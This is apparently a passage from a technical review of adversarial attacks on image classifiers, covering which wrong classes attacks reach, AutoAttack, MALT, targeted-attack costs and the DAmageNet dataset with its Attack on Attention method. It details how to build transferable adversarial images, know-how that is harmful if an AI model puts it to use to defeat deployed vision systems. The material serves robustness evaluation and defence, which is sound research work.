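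Such corrections can hardly account for all of the 42.54%. If every attack had changed the output, every correct prediction would have become wrong, so all the correct answers would have to come from images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. The labelled class ranked second to fifth for only 30.73% of the images (84.98% minus 54.25%), and DeepFool ended in a class below fifth place 7.9% of the time, according to the rank table. Even if DeepFool had reached the labelled class whenever possible, corrections would have made up only about 38.6% (30.73% plus 7.9%).

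So some perturbations probably did not survive, perhaps because rounding removed them when the pictures were stored. DeepFool's examples were fragile in the group's earlier experiment, in which Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues attacked 3,000 pictures from 60 of the Places365 classes. ResNet-50 classified 56.4% of the clean pictures correctly, but only 19.2% of DeepFool's examples. After defences that reduce the number of colour levels, smooth the picture or compress it as a JPEG, it classified 51.6% of the examples correctly.

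The 19.2% is an upper limit on corrections for those pictures. If it is roughly right for all 365 classes, more than half of the 42.54% came from perturbations that failed. Li and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, so the exact split is unknown.

### Later measurements of rank

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) looked at the ranks on ImageNet for attacks that use the network's probabilities but not its gradient. SimBA tries small patterns one after another and keeps those that lower the probability of the labelled class. Square Attack does much the same with random square patches. Tariolle and Yger ran each attack briefly, noted the most probable wrong class, and then aimed for that class.

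On ResNet-50, the early leader was the original runner-up in 100% of SimBA runs and 64% of Square Attack runs. Across five networks, however, the early leader was the class finally reached in only 35–75% of untargeted runs. Because the early leader was always the runner-up in SimBA runs on ResNet-50, the runner-up was the final class in between 35% and 75% of those runs. Tariolle and Yger attribute the mismatch to drift, which occurs because these attacks only lower the labelled class's probability, and the freed probability can go to any other class.

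The runner-up was nevertheless a good target. On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded in 79% of runs when it targeted the runner-up from the start, 80% when the target was set later to the class that had taken the lead, and 14% when the target was random.

The newest network in these tests is ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2021. There seem to be no rank counts yet for classifiers from 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that roughly 70% of the adversarial examples that transfer to another network end in one of the top five classes for the original image.

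Some attacks largely override the classifier's original ranking. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes untargeted attacks that filter the picture, for example with a 5-by-5 grid of weights. With one setting, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet produced the class "window screen". With a setting that allowed more distortion, "swing" was the most common class at 20.1%, and "window screen" was not among the top five. "Window screen" can't plausibly be the runner-up for 39.1% of ImageNet pictures, so the filter must have influenced the new class more than the original ranking did.

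### Guessing the original class from the new one

Because attacks favour certain classes, the new class carries information about the old one. Li and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Attack every picture in the first half of the data and group the pictures by their new class.
2. For each group, average the probabilities that the network gave to the originals. One imaginary picture, with equal probabilities for all classes, is part of every group, so that small groups don't produce extreme averages.
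3. When a new adversarial example arrives, find the group for its class and guess the original class with the highest average.

The only information the method uses about a picture is the class the network outputs for it. These are its success rates on the second half of the data, as ranges over the three networks.

| Attack | Original class, first guess | Original class, five guesses | Labelled class, first guess | Labelled class, five guesses |
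|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-target FGSM | 0.15–0.31% | 1.4–1.5% | 0.27–0.33% | 1.3–1.5% |
| Least-likely FGSM | 6.0–6.1% | 17.9–18.2% | 5.0–5.2% | 15.4–15.6% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 15.8–16.3% | 37.3–37.7% | 12.3–12.5% | 32.8–34.4% |
| DeepFool | 15.5–18.7% | 38.1–44.5% | 10.3–13.2% | 30.6–36.5% |

When the attack picks its target at random, the new class gives no information about the original class, so the first guess at the original does no better than chance. The paper's text gives 0.10–0.17% for this attack, but those are the network's accuracy figures. For DeepFool, the first guess is right much less often than the new class is the old runner-up, because one class can be the runner-up for many others. If "castle" often replaces "palace", "church" and "fort", then a new class of "castle" leaves at least three candidates for the original.

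With least-likely FGSM, the network outputs the labelled class for at most 0.03% of the examples. The guess still matches the label about 5% of the time, since pictures of the same scene tend to share a last-ranked class.

Li and colleagues also tried counting which original classes most often led to each new class. For untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50, five guesses based on counts included the original class almost as often as five from their method (37.65% against 37.70%), but included the labelled class less often (25.32% against 32.82%). Averaging probabilities finds the labelled class more often because the network is usually less confident when it is wrong, so its mistakes get less weight.

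An attacker can make the original class harder to guess by requiring a higher probability for the new class. On AlexNet, untargeted FGSM gave the new class an average probability of 0.48, and the first guess found the original class in 15.80% of cases. That fell to 10.34% when the attack had to reach a probability of at least 0.6, and to 8.29% at 0.9. Li and colleagues believe that the attack often can't reach the required probability with the class it would normally produce, so it ends in another, which weakens the pattern. This fits the toy example, where C overtakes B after a longer step. They didn't publish the ranks for these runs, which would have tested the explanation directly.

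### Recovering the original class by attacking again

A defender who has the picture and the network's gradient can do much better. An adversarial example that has only just crossed a decision boundary should cross back easily, so Morimoto and colleagues attack it a second time, lowering the probability of its current class until the output changes. They assume a separate detector has already identified the picture as adversarial.

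On ImageNet, a second perturbation recovered the original class for 92–100% of the examples from five white-box attacks, including FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The test used 1,000 examples per attack, all made from pictures that the network had classified correctly. When DeepFool made both perturbations, the second was about 0.3% as long as the first. Earlier, *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) used a mask learned for each picture to suppress the new class, which restored the original output for 40.64% of 5,000 examples.

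The rank of the new class matters on Places365 too. Morimoto and colleagues made targeted examples for the classes ranked second to fifth and then used FGSM for the second attack.

| First attack | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Many-step FGSM | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |

For single-step FGSM, targeting the third-ranked class instead of the second raised the average length of the perturbation from 2.4 to 12.5. A step that long can end far from the original class, with other classes in between, and the second attack may then reach one of those first. The many-step version needed a perturbation only about a quarter longer for the third-ranked class than for the runner-up, and most of its examples could still be returned to their original class.

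## AutoAttack and MALT: when the runner-up is not the best class to aim for

To measure a network's robust accuracy, a tester has to find out whether any change within the budget makes the network output a wrong class, no matter which one. If the only wrong class within reach ranks 18th and the attack aims for the runner-up, the tester wrongly counts the picture as safe. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a poor choice of target classes makes it too high.

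On Places365, about two thirds or more of DeepFool's examples ended in the runner-up class, so the runner-up is a good first guess. But another class can be nearer. In the toy example, C's boundary was half as far away as the runner-up's. Current robustness tests therefore attack several wrong classes in turn. They differ in how many classes they try and how they rank them.

### A separate run for each wrong class

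Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) showed in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that an untargeted attack can miss a reachable class even on a linear classifier. Suppose a picture has a single pixel value x, which starts at 0 and can move between −1 and 1. Class A leads B by 1 − 0.8x and leads C by 1 + 1.2x. A still leads B by 0.2 at x = 1, where B comes closest, but C leads A by 0.2 at x = −1, so C is the only wrong class within reach.

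PGD with the margin loss starts at a random point and raises the score of whichever wrong class has the highest score there. To the right of 0 that class is B, so the attack pushes x up to 1 and fails. To the left it is C, and the attack succeeds. One random start succeeds half the time, and two starts succeed 75% of the time. Running the attack once against B and once against C always succeeds.

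MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, makes a separate run for each wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y, where y is the labelled class. In a linear classifier, every local maximum of this difference is also a global one, so one run per wrong class is guaranteed to find the best perturbation within the usual budgets. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, untargeted PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the possible attacks, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable within the budget. Robust networks tend to leave few classes reachable, so untargeted attacks miss the most on these networks.

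Deep networks have no such guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 44.51% under PGD with 180 starts and 44.05% under MultiTargeted with 20 starts for each of the nine wrong classes. PGD was slightly stronger on their MNIST network, where accuracy was 88.21% under PGD and 88.43% under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is much less linear around each picture, so extra starting points help more than extra target classes.

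MultiTargeted can also save time by attacking only the highest-scoring wrong classes. With just the top two, it beat PGD at equal computation on three of four CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks. An ImageNet network with extra layers for removing noise looked more robust than its plain counterpart under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack's four parts

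PGD's results depend heavily on its step size and loss, and many published defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with poor settings. Croce and Hein (2020) removed these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts a picture as fooled if any of them succeeds:

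- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is untargeted and runs for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a boundary, also against nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack tries random square patches, up to 5,000 of them, and uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, starting at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point it has found.

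DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". With z_(1) for the highest logit, z_(2) for the next and so on, the untargeted loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest logit among the other classes) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator is the margin of the labelled class. In the toy classifier, with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the loss is −0.5 / 1.0 = −0.5. The loss is positive when the classifier is wrong.

The denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits in the toy example by 1,000 doesn't change the predicted class, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish, much as defensive distillation does, while the DLR loss stays at −0.5. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had this vanishing-gradient problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

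For a chosen class t, the loss becomes

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4)) / 2)

If the labelled class ranks first and the chosen class third, the old denominator equals the numerator, so the loss is always −1 and its gradient is zero. Replacing the third logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth avoids this.

The nine wrong classes are those with the highest scores on the original picture. They include every wrong class in a ten-class dataset, but on ImageNet they leave out 990, because attacking all 999 for 100 steps each would take 99,900 steps per picture. The untargeted version of FAB has a similar difficulty because, like DeepFool, it needs every class's gradient at every step.

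Targeting specific classes lowered accuracy much further. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 32.0% under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and 27.7% with the targeted one. On one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the untargeted attack used five runs per picture and the targeted one used nine.

Croce and Hein then tested 49 networks from published defence papers. For 48 of the networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The targeted DLR part accounted for most of AutoAttack's success on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The other parts mainly help in unusual cases. On one network, for example, FAB never succeeded and accuracy stayed at its clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

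### Error rates of robust networks under direct attack

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto gold standard for robustness tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without a defence to below 10% accuracy, so the researchers chose a milder attack to be able to tell the networks apart.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack creates as training proceeds. The table gives error rates for the most robust network on each of RobustBench's leaderboards, converted from the accuracies in *VanillaBench*. The last column averages over all listed networks.

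| Dataset and budget | Leader, clean | Leader, AutoAttack | Attack success rate on leader | Average, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 4.5% | 12.7% | 8.6% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 19.6% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 21.2% | 37.9% | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 24.9% | 55.2% | 40.4% | 67.9% |

The ImageNet leader has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, slightly below the 64% at the top of the range in *VanillaBench*'s charts. All four leaders date from 2024 and the leaderboards list no newer networks, so better ones may exist elsewhere. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network, because a defence could overfit to AutoAttack.

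*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compares AutoAttack with 100-step PGD, a weaker test, on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. These networks' accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points higher under PGD, and some of them ranked in a different order. One had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another had 46.0% and 43.1%.

### How many classes are enough

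A test may need fewer than nine target classes. The attack in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the original input, targets the runner-up first, and moves on to the next class only if that fails. It stops after three or five classes.

On CIFAR-100, which has 99 wrong classes, trying only the top three achieved 99.49% of the success of trying them all, in 3.11% of the time. Trying the top five achieved 99.82%. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the top three achieved about 99% of the success but saved less time, about two thirds, because these datasets have only nine wrong classes. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes on a perturbed picture instead of the original, which helped only a little.

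They use the plain difference z_t − z_y as the loss, without DLR's denominator. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, this loss succeeded 5,219 times and the targeted DLR loss 5,078 times. DLR succeeded on only two pictures where the plain difference failed. DLR's advantage is that it rarely fails badly. In Croce and Hein's tests, the untargeted margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

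The three-class version took about 3% as long as the untargeted version of AutoAttack and about 2% as long as the targeted one, but it was slightly weaker. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.69% under the three-class attack, 46.43% under untargeted AutoAttack and 46.12% under targeted AutoAttack. A longer version of Gao and colleagues' attack, with nine classes and 100 steps, also lowered accuracy to 46.12%.

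### MALT's ranking of the classes

AutoAttack and the minimum-margin attack both rank the wrong classes by their scores alone. MALT, from Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, ranks them by estimated distance. For a picture that the network classifies as A, it works as follows:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. For each class i, compute the gradient of its logit and calculate score_i = (z_A − z_i) / ‖gradient of z_i − gradient of z_A‖₂.
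3. Sort the classes by this score, smallest first.
4. Run Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss against the first nine, stopping at the first success.

MALT scores each class with DeepFool's linear distance formula. In the toy example, the score is 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C, so MALT would attack C first. Unlike DeepFool, MALT ranks the classes only once, at the original input, and then uses a stronger attack for the search.

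Every gap z_A − z_i is positive here, so the smallest score belongs to the nearest class. Melamed and colleagues write the gap as z_i − z_A, which is negative, so their formula for linear classifiers, taken literally, would select the farthest class.

The formula gives L2 distances, but the tests of MALT use L-infinity budgets. As in the toy example with class D, the nearest class can differ between the two norms. Dividing by the sum of the absolute gradient differences would fit these budgets better, so a different linear estimate might rank the classes better than MALT does.

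### Almost linear at medium distances

MALT's ranking is useful only if the gradients at the original image still describe the network some distance away. A ReLU network is exactly linear very close to an image and highly nonlinear far from it. Melamed and colleagues expect it to be almost linear at the "mesoscopic" scale in between, which is about the distance to the nearest adversarial examples.

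To make this precise, they measure how much the gradient changes over a move v:

α = ‖gradient at x − gradient at x + v‖ / ‖gradient at x‖

In a linear classifier, α is always zero. "Mesoscopic almost linearity" means that α becomes negligible as d, the number of values in the picture, grows, provided v is short compared with √d. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, while a change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of about 6.1.

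They prove a version of this for a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, on pictures that all lie in a flat, lower-dimensional part of the input space. The proof covers only directions at right angles to that part, where earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations exist. The networks in the experiments are far deeper than the one in the proof.

For those, the evidence is experimental. Melamed and colleagues took one robust network for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100 and moved each test picture to the edge of the budget in 100 small steps. α stayed very small when the steps went in random directions, but grew larger as small changes added up when the steps followed the gradient, as an attack does. The average α was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values. This result fits the idea only loosely, because the definition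 requires α to shrink as d grows, and it compares just two networks.

For several pictures, the logits changed almost linearly along the path to an adversarial example. They did not for one picture where MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear around pictures that are hard to attack. If so, MALT's linear estimate is least reliable on the pictures that AutoAttack misses. The estimate can still help, because it only has to rank a reachable class among the first nine.

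### What the better ranking gains

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on five robust ImageNet networks of two recent designs, Swin and ConvNeXt. The test set had 5,000 pictures, so each picture counts for 0.02 percentage points.

| Network | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, MALT | Extra pictures fooled | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2 times |
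| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2 times |
| ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9 times |
| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0 times |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0 times |

On four CIFAR-100 networks, MALT's gain over AutoAttack was between 0 and 0.07 points, and MALT was 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast. It also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did.

The extra pictures show that a low-ranked class can be the right target. In two of the ImageNet examples, the successful classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, outside the nine classes AutoAttack targets. But such pictures are very rare. Swin-L classified 3,959 of the 5,000 clean pictures correctly. AutoAttack fooled it on 964 of them and MALT on 967, so AutoAttack had already found 99.7% of MALT's successes. Extending the ranking from the top 100 classes to all 1,000 did not change the result.

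The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of target classes. When Melamed and colleagues combined MALT's ranking with FAB instead of Auto-PGD, Swin-L's accuracy was 60.64%, 0.80 points higher than with Auto-PGD and 0.74 points higher than under AutoAttack.

The ranking clearly improves the order of the attacks. On Swin-L, the class that MALT ranked first accounted for many more of the successes than the runner-up did when Auto-PGD targeted classes in order of their logits. So the estimated distance predicts the easiest class better than the logit does. A test that tries nine classes gains little from the better order, but an attacker with time for only one class could gain more.

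MALT is faster mostly because it leaves out parts of AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues count forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. For a picture on which every attack fails, AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes and MALT needs 1,900. Square Attack accounts for 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes and FAB for 2,727. The two Auto-PGD parts account for the other 2,000, about as many as MALT needs.

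Dropping Square Attack and FAB was safe on these nine networks but might not be on others, because MALT uses gradients both to rank the classes and to attack them. On the network where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, the targeted DLR attack reduced it only to 32.34%, so a test using only gradients could badly overstate the network's robustness.

There seems to be no newer rule for choosing which classes to target in a robustness test. Melamed and colleagues suggest that an estimate that also accounts for the network's curvature might do better. It could fool these networks on at most a few more pictures per thousand than AutoAttack does, so its advantage would have to be mainly speed.

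### The cost of a chosen class on larger images

Some classes are much harder to reach than others. This is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs one particular class than for a test that tries nine, which can still succeed if a few are bad choices. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied how image size affects the difficulty of reaching a particular class in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.

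They used three sets of images: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, dishes in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures classified by which of ten generators made them. They scaled every image to four sizes and trained separate networks for each size. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures, first with no target class and then with each possible target class.

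Taking square roots converts their figures to lengths. The table shows the perturbation length needed with a chosen target class, divided by the length needed without one. In each cell, the first number is for the average target class and the second is for the hardest.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1.95 / 2.50 | 1.82 / 2.12 | 1.47 / 1.72 | 1.50 / 1.77 |
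| Dishes | 1.89 / 2.34 | 1.78 / 2.24 | 1.71 / 2.04 | 1.62 / 2.10 |
| AI-generated | 1.86 / 2.54 | 1.51 / 1.85 | 1.59 / 1.93 | 1.97 / 2.55 |

Forcing a chosen class usually took less extra perturbation on larger images, but not for the AI-generated pictures at the largest size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the perturbations there are tiny, which makes the ratio less reliable. The networks also differ between sizes. For these pictures, the most robust was a MobileNet at the two smallest sizes, an EfficientNet at the next and a CLIP-based network at the largest. Only the row for dishes has the same design, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at every size, and its average extra perturbation falls steadily as the images get larger.

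Larger images were generally easier to attack, at least by the measure they used. For dishes, the typical change per colour value in an untargeted attack fell from about 4.5 steps out of 255 at the smallest size to 1.9 at the largest. The total L2 length of the change still rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the largest images have 39 times as many values.

They also prove that the extra cost of a chosen class should vanish as images grow. If a mean squared change of γ is enough for an untargeted attack, then for a chosen class it is enough to allow

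γ × (1 + 2 × √(ln(1/V) / (π × n × γ)))²

where n is the number of values in the image and V is the smallest share of the input space that the network assigns to any class. As n grows, the bracket approaches 1. The proof is informative only if the pictures of each class are spread widely over the input space. The same paper's measurements indicate that real classes occupy a share that shrinks very quickly as images get larger, so the theorem can't explain the falling costs in the table. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, in the images or in the networks.

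## DAmageNet: a published set of adversarial images built with a second-class loss

DAmageNet is a set of adversarial images that anyone can download and use to test a classifier. The attacks in the last section mostly use the gradients of the network under test, but the makers of a published set can't know which networks people will test. They have to build the images on a surrogate model and rely on transfer to other networks.

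*Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability* (Chen, 2020), a bachelor's thesis from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes both the attack used to make DAmageNet, called Attack on Attention, and two releases of the images. Like the margin loss, the attack compares the correct class with the runner-up, but it uses their heat maps instead of their logits.

### How a heat map is computed

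A heat map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one class. In the "salamander" map of a salamander photograph, the pixels on the animal should have the highest values. Networks of quite different designs tend to produce similar maps for the same picture, and Chen gives several examples. An attack that disturbs the map on one network might therefore disturb it on others.

The maps come from a method named softmax gradient layer-wise relevance propagation. It gives every class a starting value and passes these values back through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. With p for the probabilities, the starting values for the map of class t are

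R_t = p_t × (1 − p_t) for class t itself

R_n = −p_t × p_n for every other class n

Each map's starting values are the rates at which p_t changes as each logit rises. In the toy classifier, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A's map starts from 0.25 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.09 for C. B's map starts from 0.21 for B, −0.16 for A and −0.06 for C. The negative values cancel pixels that also support other classes, so each map shows what is specific to its class.

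Attack on Attention measures the size of each map by summing the absolute values of its pixels. Based on the starting values alone, the map for the more probable of two classes is at least as large as the map for the other. Shrinking the correct class's map relative to another class's should therefore tend to bring the two classes closer in rank.

### The loss and the update loop

Let a be the size of the correct class's map and b the size of the map of the class in second place. Chen tried two ways of comparing them, both of which the attack minimises:

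- The difference form is a − b. It follows the Carlini-Wagner loss, with map sizes in place of logits.
- The logarithmic form is log(a) − log(b), which depends only on the ratio of a to b.

The final version, the combined loss, also includes the cross-entropy that PGD uses:

log(a) − log(b) − 1000 × cross-entropy

As with the untargeted margin loss, the second-place class is the runner-up at first but can change from step to step. Chen first defines it as the class with the second-highest probability. Taken literally, this would often be the correct class once the attack has succeeded, which would make a and b equal. A later chapter of the thesis avoids this problem by using the most probable class other than the correct one.

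The update loop works as follows:

1. Start from the original.
2. Compute the heat maps, the loss and the gradient of the loss.
3. Divide the gradient by the average of its absolute values, multiply it by 2 and subtract it from the picture. The average colour value then moves by 2 steps out of 255, and values with a large gradient move further.
4. If any value has moved more than 25.5 steps from the original, bring it back to that limit.
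5. Repeat until the root mean square change exceeds 7 steps, which takes about ten rounds.

The limit of 25.5/255 is more than six times the usual L-infinity limit of 4/255, but the stopping rule makes the total change smaller than that ratio suggests. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a root mean square change of 7/255 has an L2 norm of about 10.7, compared with 6.1 for a change of 4/255 in every value.

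### Why the logarithm matters

Chen compared the losses by building adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and testing them on six other networks, all designed between 2014 and 2017. Two of the losses in the table use only the correct class's map, one by shrinking it and the other by changing its shape.

| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
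| Carlini-Wagner | 66.6% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 37.9% | 28.8% |
| PGD (cross-entropy) | 67.8% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Shrink the correct class's map | 66.8% | 57.2% | 54.8% | 43.9% | 41.6% | 33.0% |
| Change its shape | 67.1% | 56.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Difference form | 50.2% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 34.1% | 32.9% | 21.7% |
| Logarithmic form | 74.9% | 64.2% | 59.2% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 36.3% |
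| Combined loss | 78.7% | 64.9% | 63.9% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 41.0% |

The attention losses all fooled ResNet-50 itself nearly every time, so they differ in how well their adversarial images transfer to other networks. On DenseNet-121, adding the second class in the difference form lowered the success rate from 66.8% to 50.2%, while adding it in the logarithmic form raised the rate to 74.9%. The ranking is the same on all six networks.

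Chen suggests that the logarithm helps because the absolute values in heat maps vary a lot between networks, and a ratio removes the scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the maps by a constant would multiply the gradient of the difference form by the same constant, which step 3 of the loop divides out.

A one-unit change in either map has the same effect on the difference form, while the logarithmic form depends on the proportional change in each map. Suppose the attack has already fooled the surrogate, and the correct class's map has shrunk to 2 while the wrong class's map has grown to 10. Raising the wrong class's map to 11 improves the difference form by 1 and the logarithmic form by 0.10. Lowering the correct class's map to 1.5 improves the difference form by 0.5 and the logarithmic form by 0.29.

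After the surrogate's output has changed, the difference form may mostly enlarge the map of whichever wrong class the surrogate now outputs. The logarithmic form keeps removing evidence for the correct class, which is probably more useful against other networks because their most likely wrong class may be different. This would explain why even the loss that ignores the second class transfers better than the difference form. Chen didn't track both map sizes during the attack or otherwise test this explanation.

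Chen started the comparison with 1,000 random validation images and skipped those that the target model misclassified before the attack. The percentages are therefore attack success rates, although Chen calls them transfer rates and calls similar figures in later tables error rates. If roughly 700 images remained, a rate of 78.7% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the combined loss's gains over the logarithmic form are less certain than the difference form's poor results.

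One result elsewhere in the thesis doesn't fit the rule about skipped images. A ResNeXt-101 network with built-in denoising had rates of 18.0%, 18.2% and 18.7% under three attacks, which looks like a constant share of images it misclassifies even without an attack. Perhaps Chen actually skipped the images the surrogate misclassified. That would add ordinary errors to every figure in the table, but roughly the same number for each loss, so it would hardly affect the comparison between losses.

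### The choice of surrogate

The surrogate matters even more than the loss. With the combined loss, the success rate on DenseNet-121 was 39.0% for examples built on Inception-v3, 55.9% for ResNet-152, 78.4% for ResNet-50 and 91.4% for VGG-19. Plain PGD on VGG-19 reached 87.1%, more than Attack on Attention reached with any of the other three surrogates. Chen thinks VGG-19 may be a good surrogate because its heat maps are much clearer than those of the other networks.

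Attack on Attention changes only the loss, so it combines easily with other methods for improving transfer. The most useful one in Chen's tests computes the gradient on several darker copies of the picture, each with its pixel values divided by a different power of two. When adversarial images built on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, this method raised the success rate of Attack on Attention from 78.4% to 90.5% and that of PGD from 67.8% to 81.2%.

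### The 2019 release: 96,020 screened images

Chen and colleagues released the first set in December 2019. The thesis calls this set DAmageNet2 because it describes the later set first. The first set contains roughly 100 adversarial examples for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, made from ImageNet training images.

An earlier variant of Attack on Attention produced the DAmageNet images. It used the plain ratio a / b instead of its logarithm, reshaped so that the gradient doesn't become too small when the ratio falls below 1. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the attack modified each image in at most 20 small steps, stopping once a second network, Inception-v3, also changed its output.

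Chen then removed many of the results. An image stayed in the set only if it passed two tests:

- Inception-v3 had to output the same wrong class as VGG-19.
- NASNet-Large, Inception-ResNet-v2, Xception and DenseNet-121 all had to get the image wrong.

This failure screen keeps only images that chosen models get wrong. It left 96,020 images, with an average root mean square pixel change of about 4.2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

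Fifteen networks without a defence misclassified 81.8% to 99.9% of the DAmageNet images, but only 4.8% to 22.5% of the clean originals. The clean error rates are low partly because the originals are training images, and such networks are normally trained on them. NASNet-Large, for example, misclassified 4.8% of the originals but 17.8% of the validation images.

Six of the 15 networks were used to make or screen the set, so their high error rates don't show that the images transfer to other networks. Four of them had error rates of 99.9% because Chen had removed the images they classified correctly. Inception-v3's error rate was 96.7%, although it should have misclassified every remaining image, so something about the images or the test must have changed after the screening. One possible cause is rounding of the pixel values when the files were saved.

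Chen and colleagues had described the attack as needing no queries to the tested networks. That is true of the other nine, whose error rates ranged from 81.8% for ResNet-152 to 99.7% for VGG-16. But the screen raised these rates too, because an image that fools six networks is more likely than average to fool a seventh. Several of the nine also closely resemble the screening networks. VGG-16 is a slightly shallower VGG-19, and DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 are deeper versions of DenseNet-121.

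Results with JPEG compression give some idea of how much the screening contributed. When Chen compressed the 2019 images before classification, the error rate fell by an average of 17.6 points on the five networks used only to screen them, and by 7.7 points on the other nine. On the unscreened 2020 set, the error rates of the same five networks fell by only 2 to 3 points each, about as much as for most of the others. Many images in the 2019 set had probably only just fooled the screening networks, so a small change was enough to restore the right answer.

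The same attack had lower success rates on images that had not been screened. On 100 random images, it succeeded on 85% to 98% of them, depending on the target, even though it could query the target after each step and continue until the output changed. Chen acknowledges that the rates on the published set are higher because the images were selected in advance.

The screen also makes the 2019 set a poor source for studying which wrong class a network outputs. VGG-19 and Inception-v3 output the same wrong class for these images because Chen discarded the cases where their outputs differed.

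### The 2020 release: all 50,000 validation images

For the second set, Chen attacked every ImageNet validation image and kept all the results. The surrogate was again VGG-19, but this attack used the combined loss and the darker copies. The average root mean square change rose to about 7.2 steps.

The error rate was over 85% on all 13 networks without a defence and over 70% on five adversarially trained networks. These rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack, so they aren't comparable with the success rates in the earlier table. The last column below gives the lowest attack success rate consistent with each pair of error rates, calculated with the formula from the first section.

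| Network | Error rate, clean | Error rate, DAmageNet | Attack success rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (surrogate) | 38.6% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 93.9% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 28.7% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| NASNet-Large | 17.8% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
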